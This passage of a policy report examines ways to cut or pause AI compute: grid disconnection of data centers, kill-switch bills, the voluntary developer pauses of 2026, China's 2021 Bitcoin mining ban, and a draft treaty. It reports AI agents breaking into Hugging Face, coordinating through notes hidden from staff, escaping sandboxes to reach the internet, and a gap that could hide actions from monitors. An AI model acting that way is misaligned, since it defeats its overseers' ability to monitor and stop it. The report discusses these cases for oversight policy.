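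The safest way to make the cut is to have data center operators shut down their servers in an agreed order, so that demand falls gradually and the backup generators never start. If the utility disconnects the data centers instead, the grid loses all of that demand at once, while the chips keep running on backup power.

NERC warns that large users returning all at once can also unbalance the grid, so operators would have to bring the data centers back in stages when the cut ended.

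### Powers meant for electricity shortages

Officials can already restrict large electricity users in some circumstances, but lawmakers created these powers to deal with shortages. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that US grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site on the grounds that its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

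The main federal emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. It lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate electricity or connect their facilities. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) explains that the Energy Department defines the emergency it covers as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". A dangerous AI system in a data center with enough electricity doesn't fit that definition, and section 202(c) mainly lets the Secretary make suppliers produce more.

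*The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers over the grid intended for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. The Energy Department has issued more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. In 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the order for the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, ruling that section 202(c) is a narrow, last-resort power for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. The case did not involve AI, but the ruling would make it harder to defend stretching the section to cut off a data center's electricity.

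Texas has a more direct power under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that covers users drawing 75 MW or more. New users of that size must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them when the grid is so short of power that operators have to cut off customers. Before a shortage becomes that severe, the state's grid operator can also tell some large users to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. Texas will therefore have some of the switches needed for a compute cut, but the legislature would have to allow their use for that purpose.

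Switching data centers to backup generators helps the grid but doesn't reduce compute, because every chip can keep running. During a heat wave in the summer of 2026, PJM asked the Energy Department for authority to call on standby generators, the third such request that year according to *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days*, a blog post about power systems (kilovar1959, 2026). PJM also warned data centers that it might ask them to run on their own power, but it never did, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*.

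Federal regulators are now writing rules for large electricity users, also to protect the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their terms for large users, according to *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Rewrite Large-Load* (Patel, 2026). *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centers more responsibility during shortages.

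In July FERC had also ordered NERC to produce the first enforceable reliability standards for data centers and other large computing sites by the end of 2026. NERC expects to add requirements in 2027 for staying connected through voltage disturbances. Such rules would prevent accidents like those in Virginia, but they wouldn't help anyone cut compute. NERC's draft registration rule might be more useful for that, because it would at least give officials a list of whom to call in an emergency. Wharton explains that the rule would require owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW to register if they connect at 100 kV or more.

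Colgan and colleagues think that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic option for now is a court order to the data center operator. They consider disconnection from the grid a weak fallback at best. A court order could also cover the generators and gas turbines, which an order to the utility would leave running. But Heatmap notes that a court order might take so long that the AI system could copy itself elsewhere first.

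Congress could shorten the delay by passing a law that names the official who may order a shutdown, sets the evidence required and specifies what operators must switch off. According to the paper, current policy proposals concentrate on who should make the decision and neglect how to carry it out. Changing the law would probably be easier than removing backup power from data centers that are already running, so backup power may remain an obstacle after the law has changed.

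### From one building to the whole world

Even a cut aimed at one AI system may involve several sites. Powerful systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues write that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

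Officials would have to cut power to a very large number of buildings worldwide. A Harvard study of 403 large US data centers found that they used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, according to Common Dreams' *'Red Flag': Data Centers Emit as Much Climate Pollution as Denmark*. That is an average draw of about 23 MW each. The study's lead author, Gianluca Guidi, said more than 1,000 such facilities were already operating and companies planned another 2,000. Many data centers do work unrelated to AI, and cutting power to a shared building would stop every tenant's work.

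The white paper covers only what US authorities could do domestically. It leaves out international coordination, controls within AI models, and general grid security. It also excludes systems that can move to other computers faster than officials can find them and order a shutdown, because cutting the power is unlikely to work against such systems.

A worldwide cut would aim to stop an AI system that can move between data centers by leaving it nowhere else to run. Governments would have to act at about the same time, because a system with money or stolen credentials could rent compute in another country within minutes. Even a well-coordinated cut would have to outlast the diesel supply at each site, which operators could stretch by running only a few racks.

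Speed matters less if the purpose is to slow AI research over a year or two. A two-week wait for a court order would take up only about 2% of a two-year cut, and most large sites would run out of stored diesel soon afterwards if they tried to run at full power. Governments would then have to block fuel deliveries and shut down the on-site gas plants.

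## Government orders to developers, and the stops of 2026

A government that can order the people who run the chips to switch them off doesn't need to control the electricity. Backup generators and gas turbines then make no difference, nobody has to install new hardware, and the first orders could go to a handful of companies. But an order works only if the company is willing and able to obey it.

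How much compute such orders would remove depends on who receives them. If the five best-equipped American developers had switched everything off at the end of 2025, the world would have lost about 40–50% of its working compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. If they had stopped research and training but continued to serve customers, the loss would have been about 20–25%, assuming all five split their compute between these two uses as evenly as OpenAI did. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so a real cut would also require orders to the owners, who could otherwise rent the idle chips to somebody else.

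Lawmakers in Washington have mostly worked on something narrower, the power to stop a single AI system that has gone wrong.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.)

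The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

For comparison with training caps, suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40% of its rated speed, the chip would perform this many operations in that time:

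50 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 14 times the ceiling of 10^25 FLOP that many proposals use. If computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy a larger training run, so the threshold will rise by itself. The bill allows for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. But the $6 million that Buterin cited for DeepSeek's model is so far below the threshold that only a drastic revision would cover it.

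A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also lists throttling, but the bill only requires the department to consider mandating it, along with reducing a system's compute, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to an earlier version. The list does not include stopping a training run.

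The secretary of homeland security could order any of the required actions after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. But first the secretary would have to determine that one of these had happened outside a test:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
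- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator never intended, for instance by getting at its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission.

Officials would therefore not have to wait for deaths before issuing an order, but they couldn't issue one based on a forecast alone. They would have no grounds to stop a training run that looked dangerous if nothing had yet gone wrong.

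Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could then check this through audits, operating data or an inspection.

A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force during that time and while the department considered the request. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. This would remove much of the delay that Colgan and colleagues expect from a court order, because the company would have to comply while it contested the order.

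Officials could take longer to learn of an incident than it would take to stop the system, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is far too long if the system is copying itself onto other computers, and officials would depend on the victims or the press to tell them sooner.

Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days would cost $500 million, as much as the smallest covered company earns from its system in a year. A much larger company could keep ignoring the order for longer if it thought complying would ruin it, though the attorney general could also take the company to court.

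The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Lieu called these "a difficult problem", since a developer can't fix copies that other people already have.

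In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to the fourth-highest post in their leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills and California's panel

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a way to shut it down. The government would have no power to order its use, so the decision would rest with the companies. On September 16 Kennedy tried to pass the bill without a vote, which requires every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the rule was so open-ended that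 it could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected that as another delay.

Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on September 24, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. By then Axios had reported that AI companies were building emergency brakes, though researchers didn't know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them. A rule that only requires companies to have a switch might not change much.

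It could matter more for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to granting the power needed to deal with a dangerous training run. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's main obstacle may be a different clause, which would stop states from adding certain obligations of their own. On November 19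 Trahan published the outline of a version that keeps stricter state laws, but the full text was still unpublished a week later.

Senator Bernie Sanders's broader bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set its rules, according to his office. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

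California is still studying the idea. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that creates a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required one. He blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI, The Indian Express (2026) reports. The order doesn't require any company to build a switch.

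### How to slow developers while their chips keep running

Shutting down a model after an incident does not stop AI research from speeding up. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes four ways for the government to slow the leading companies. It appeared in summer 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of those companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The group developed the proposals in less than a week and calls them tentative. It thinks the government could impose a simple version with almost no preparation, though some measures might need congressional approval.

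Under a pause, companies would have to stop making their best models more capable, including models that only their own staff use. To enforce this, the government could require them to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Compliance would be fairly simple to audit, and the companies could keep earning money. But they could still prepare training data ahead of the pause, and their engineers could still make inference more efficient, so the group sees this as a stopgap. A pause would also do nothing against a dangerous model that is already on sale, which could end up with more chips than before.

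One option, compute quotas, would let companies resume training on a small scale. At least 70% of their compute would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how the companies used their chips. The companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because otherwise they could develop new models with compute that officially served customers.

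Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the group would require companies to publish all the results from the safety share and most of the code, with exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. A company that used this share to improve its products would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got for free. The group would start with about 5% for safety and raise the share once the rules worked.

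Under these quotas, the effective share of compute for new models would be 10%, because the group assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute. Compared with OpenAI's even split in 2025, this would cut the compute for its research and training by about 80% with no chips switched off.

But a quota is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 10% share will match the original 50% after t years, where:

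0.10 × 2.5^t = 0.50, so t ≈ 1.8 years

From then on the company would have as much research compute as before the quotas, though still much less than it would have had without them. To keep the absolute amount down, the government would have to tighten the quotas or limit new chips.

A proposed rule would let companies use a model to help develop AI only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Training runs, research by people and service to customers would continue. Auditors would have to judge whether the models' work counted as AI research, which is harder than counting chips. The rule would have little effect while models improved slowly and a large effect if they improved very fast, which is when the group thinks the danger is greatest. It would also delay when a new model could sabotage research or shape its own successor. The group recommends choosing either this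 rule or the quotas.

**A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum. Any work could continue as long as the estimate stayed below it. In the group's example, the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, which good regulation could reduce to about 40%. Spread over three companies for 18 months, or 54 company-months, that comes to:

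1 − (1 − 0.40)^(1/54) ≈ 0.9% per company per month

The group rounds this to 1%. Since regulation is meant to slow development, 18 months is probably too short. If this stage took three years, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.5% to give the same total.

The group thinks this would be the best option if the government carried it out well, because it rewards companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. But it would be harder to trust in practice.

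Nobody can check such an estimate against experience, companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Quotas apply to every company equally, which makes such abuse easier to see.

All four options would slow only American companies. The group puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China relies heavily on copying their models and methods. A domestic slowdown could therefore last about a year, the lower end of what Buterin asks for. The group thinks that if other countries joined without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could quickly set up reliable checks on how the others were using theirs.

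The group's members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but they agree on doing so once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030.

### What actually stopped in 2026

No government has tried any of these options, but some AI work did stop in 2026. The table gives the main cases.

| Who acted | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
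|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Some access to the models | Temporarily |
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | One kind of training for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models took unauthorized actions in tests | Some training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
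| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

Of these stops, only the Commerce Department's restrictions came from a government. Lieu cited them when he introduced his bill, according to Arab 48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026). The restrictions suggest that Washington can already limit a finished model without a new law. But limiting who may use a model leaves the chips free for other work, and the company can keep training its next model.

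In its summer pause, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to The Stack. Its service to customers continued, as tbreak noted for users in the United Arab Emirates. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs resumed while the largest planned one stayed on hold. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on August 28.

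Anthropic's pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Nolan (2026). The company told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause for safety as long as its safeguards were working. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says the company paused only the riskier training environments.

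OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have begun on September 20, the date the Press Trust of India gives for the incident. OpenAI also spoke of resuming "internal inference", which implies that its customers had kept their service.

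Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to escape while evading its monitors. This is encouraging, but OpenAI both ran the test and reported the result.

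Companies can stop their own work almost at once, but in the Hugging Face case, noticing the problem took much longer. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had cooperated for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. A kill switch would not have helped during those months, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

OpenAI has since set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. If everything goes to plan, the work would stop within about an hour, compared with the 15 days that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow just to notify the government.

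Outsiders could check very little of this while it was happening. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has arranged an independent review of its own incidents by METR.

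The visible downside was delay. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, and each covered only part of its work. A company could accept a delay that small voluntarily, so the pauses are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a year-long order.

These stops halted particular training runs, tests or services, but none of them reduced the world's total compute. Owners could still use their chips, and new ones kept arriving.

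### The dispute over slowing down

The strongest support for a slowdown comes from inside the industry. The Pacing the Frontier letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei argued in his September essay that AI was advancing faster than safety measures, and that safety research needed time to catch up. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Evaluators alone wouldn't slow AI development, but the AI Futures Project's quotas would depend on people with that kind of access.

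President Trump rejects the idea. He called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also regards AI as essential to competing with other countries and to the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The fear of bankruptcy would be reasonable if companies had to switch off most of their chips for a year, but it is less convincing as an objection to the AI Futures Project's pause, under which they would use all their compute to serve paying customers.

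Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September he and six technology executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed it. Huang and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposed Amodei's call for collective action. Nvidia would lose a great deal from a halt to new chips, but much less from a rule about how developers use the chips they buy.

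Other critics doubt that a kill switch is the right tool. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. The months of unnoticed cooperation at OpenAI support his emphasis on monitoring. They are a weaker argument against a switch, which is needed only after monitoring has found something but takes time to build and test. The Indian Express warns that hackers could take over a shutdown mechanism and use it.

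The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for legislation. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

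## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China banned the mining of Bitcoin, a digital currency that is mined with specialized computers. Within weeks the worldwide Bitcoin network lost more than a third of its computing power, but it recovered all of it by the end of the year. The ban was similar to switching off a large part of the world's AI chips, which no government has yet done.

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at a numerical puzzle trillions of times a second, and whoever solves it adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. Anyone can see how hard the puzzles are and how long they take to solve, and can therefore estimate the hashrate, the number of guesses all the world's machines make per second:

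hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average seconds per block

Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty about every two weeks so that a block takes roughly ten minutes. In late May 2021 the difficulty was 25.05 trillion, according to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021). At 600 seconds per block, miners would have been making about 1.8 × 10^20 guesses a second, or 180 exahashes per second (EH/s).

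### From a statement to a power cut in four weeks

On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". The cabinet had never targeted miners before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The cabinet wanted to protect the financial system and reduce carbon emissions.

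Provincial and local governments then issued the orders. Inner Mongolia banned mining in May. On June 9, a prefecture in Xinjiang told officials at an industrial park full of miners to shut them down by 2 p.m. that day, and Qinghai province issued its own order within hours, as The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) reports. Yunnan targeted miners who bought electricity privately from power plants. Fortune (2021) noted that forcing them onto the state grid would also make it easier to cut them off later.

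Many miners expected Sichuan to spare them, because the government's complaint was partly about coal and most of the province's electricity comes from dams, according to Caixin Global's *Sichuan to shutter crypto mining in sweeping crackdown* (2021). But on June 18 the province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mining businesses. The order, translated in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*, also called for electricity use to be monitored and progress to be reported daily. Within a day, three of the world's five largest mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) had lost 10–22% of their hashrate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021).

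Officials in Sichuan could move this fast because the state owned the main grid and they didn't need a court's permission. Miners also had little reason to install the backup generators that protect AI data centers. An interruption costs a miner only the income from the lost hours, and diesel power usually costs more than the coins mined with it are worth.

The 26 businesses were the ones that had registered with the government and tried to cooperate. The authorities had more trouble reaching smaller miners who took electricity from private hydropower plants, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. A register of AI chips could create the same problem, since owners who expect a shutdown have a reason not to register.

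On September 24 the national planning agency and ten other government bodies issued a broader notice. It banned new mines, required existing ones to close, and barred power plants from supplying them. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the notice also covered small hydropower plants and mines disguised as data centers. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), local officials were to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other digital industries. China was therefore removing one use of computing while protecting the rest, which is easier when the banned machines have no other use.

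### How far the hashrate fell, and how fast it recovered

The worldwide hashrate fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), a report for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which publishes the best-known estimates of where mining takes place. Other measures give larger falls because they compare different dates. Forkast reports a 53% drop, from a peak of 180.67 EH/s in May to a low of 84.79 EH/s on July 3.

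Bitcoin's daily hashrate was lowest on June 27, at 57.47 EH/s, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The actual loss was probably smaller than this figure suggests. The network was producing only about 100 blocks a day in late June, and at that rate chance alone typically shifts a daily estimate by about 10%.

The slowdown was visible to everyone. Blocks took 13.9 minutes on average in the two weeks before July 3, according to The Block's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*, so the software had to lower the difficulty by:

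1 − 10/13.9 ≈ 28%

This restored the normal pace of blocks and made mining more profitable for the remaining miners. Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins per block however many machines compete. If 38% of the machines stop, each of the others earns 1/0.62, or about 1.6, times as many coins as before. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that a ban in one country therefore attracts miners elsewhere until the hashrate recovers, provided the ban doesn't permanently lower Bitcoin's price. A shortage of new machines can delay the recovery.

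By early September the hashrate had risen by as much as 55% from its July low, Fortune (2021) reported, recovering about half of the loss. NBC Philadelphia reported a complete recovery after about five months. The Cambridge Centre's daily series showed a slightly slower recovery, with the hashrate "almost fully recovered" on December 21. On January 3, 2022, *Bitcoin Hashrate Mints New All-Time Highs* (Malwa, 2022) reported a record hashrate.

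### Where the machines went

Some owners sold their machines and others shipped them abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks loaded with processors crossing the border from China and Kazakh mining companies getting large numbers of calls from owners looking for space. Kazakhstan also developed a busy trade in used machines.

The change in national shares makes this migration look faster than it was. Between April and August 2021, the US share of the world's hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. But China had held 46% in April, and removing it from the total would have multiplied every other country's share by about 1.85. The US share would have risen to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15% even if neither country had received any machines.

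Absolute figures are a better guide. The Cambridge Centre estimates that US hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of that growth came from new equipment. One North American company told The Information that it would add 100,000 machines in a year, or 10 EH/s at the speed it gave. Nobody knows exactly how much of the recovery came from machines moved out of China, but moving them seems to have taken between a few weeks and several months.

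Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. Power outages and a week-long internet shutdown then interrupted mining, and the government raised taxes and began closing unregistered mines. If the machines used 40–60 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible range for the time, 27 EH/s would have required 1.1 to 1.6 GW. Colossus 2 alone now draws about that much, so a country that wanted to take in the world's displaced AI chips would need a great deal of spare electricity.

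### The mining that stayed in China

China's recorded share of Bitcoin's hashrate was zero in July and August 2021, then rose to 22.29%, or 30 EH/s, in September. The Cambridge Centre doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in a month, and thinks many miners had never stopped.

The centre estimates locations from the internet addresses of miners in a few cooperating pools, which cover about a third of the network. Miners can disguise their addresses by routing their connections through another country. This is probably why the centre's estimates include substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, where nobody can find an industry of that size. Chinese miners seem to have stopped disguising their addresses once they felt safer.

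Bitcoin's block records confirm the worldwide fall in mining. China had a 46% share of the world's mining, so if the entire 38% fall happened there, more than 80% of Chinese mining stopped. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* gives a similar figure.

The cut didn't last. In January 2022 China had 21.11% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, about 40 EH/s, or nearly half of what it had before the ban. Miners who operated in secret used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity, and had help from people who were supposed to stop them. Forkast reports that one official lost his post and his Communist Party membership for supporting mining.

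Philpot (2026) estimates in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that China still had 12.2% of the world's hashrate, or 115 EH/s, in mid-2026. His employer, Luxor, sells services to miners, and any estimate of an illegal industry is rough. But his figure is well above the 80 EH/s or so that China had before the ban, presumably because miners replaced old machines with faster ones. Some miners now take advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data-center construction, according to South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

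Even the open record of blocks doesn't show where computing power was lost. In December 2025 a widely quoted post attributed a sudden drop of 100 EH/s to a new crackdown in Xinjiang. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that the steepest falls were in pools serving North America and estimated that the crackdown removed only about 20 EH/s.

### How AI chips differ from mining machines

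Mining machines are much easier to move. A typical one in 2021 weighed about 14 kg, drew about 3 kW and cooled itself with fans, so it could run in a shed. Miners were also used to moving, as many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for the rainy season's cheap hydropower. According to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), this raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1% in 2020.

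By contrast, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws about 120 kW and needs liquid cooling. AI infrastructure costs about $8–15 million per megawatt, compared with $0.7–1 million for mining, according to figures from the investment firm CoinShares cited by Frances in *Bitcoin News Today*. The owner of a large AI cluster could ship the chips abroad in weeks but might wait a year or more for a building that could run them. Older equipment is easier to house, since a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and is cooled by fans.

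AI chips are also less useful when scattered. Mining machines work independently and need only an ordinary internet connection, so they can do as much work in separate sheds as in one hall. Large training runs, however, need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over very fast links. A cut would therefore be easier to enforce against training than against inference.

Concentrated ownership is probably the biggest advantage an AI cut would have over the mining ban. Chinese officials had to hunt for small miners across several provinces, whereas five companies own most of the world's AI compute. These companies have shareholders, known addresses and other businesses to lose, and would find it hard to move a cluster secretly. But a 90% cut would have to reach many smaller owners too.

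A large AI data center is easier to find than a shed full of Bitcoin mining machines. But AI chips produce no public record like Bitcoin's blocks, so nobody could calculate from outside how much compute was still running. Governments could announce a 90% cut and achieve only 70% without knowing it. They would need inspections and other ways to detect hidden chips.

Resale value would make an AI cut harder to maintain. Under China's ban, a mining machine was worth only what a buyer abroad or a secret miner would pay, but that was enough for owners to move machines by the truckload. An H100 server is worth several times as much per kilogram, and a worldwide shortage would raise the price of any compute still available. Owners of idle chips would therefore face growing pressure to sell or restart them as the cut went on.

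China gave miners no prospect of switching their machines back on legally, so they had a strong reason to leave the country or mine in secret. Owners of AI chips might instead wait out a cut of one or two years if they trusted governments to end it on time, though they would lose a large part of each chip's useful life.

The comparison is limited mainly because other countries welcomed the machines. The United States had cheap electricity, space for new machines and some states with favorable laws, and Kazakhstan at first took in as many as it could. In a worldwide cut, chips could move openly only to countries that refused to join, so the quick recovery of the total hashrate is weak evidence that such a cut would fail. China's hidden miners are more relevant, because they could not mine legally at home and still restored nearly half of the country's earlier computing power within about seven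 months.

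## An agreement between states to gather and switch off chips

China's Bitcoin miners could move abroad because other countries wanted their machines. Governments that cut AI compute together could prevent such moves by accepting the same limits and checking on each other. In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would cap training, so most chips would keep running, but it would also create the registers, declared data centers and inspectors that a worldwide cut would need.

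The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its restrictions would last until people knew how to build such AI safely, which the authors think could take decades. Buterin wants restrictions for only one or two years. Some of the draft's terms that look excessive make more sense over the longer period.

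### Two governments with a veto

Any country could join, but the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. They would appoint the head of a technical body that kept the registers and organized inspections, and either could veto its actions. In an emergency, the head could immediately tighten the limits on training, cluster size and research, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

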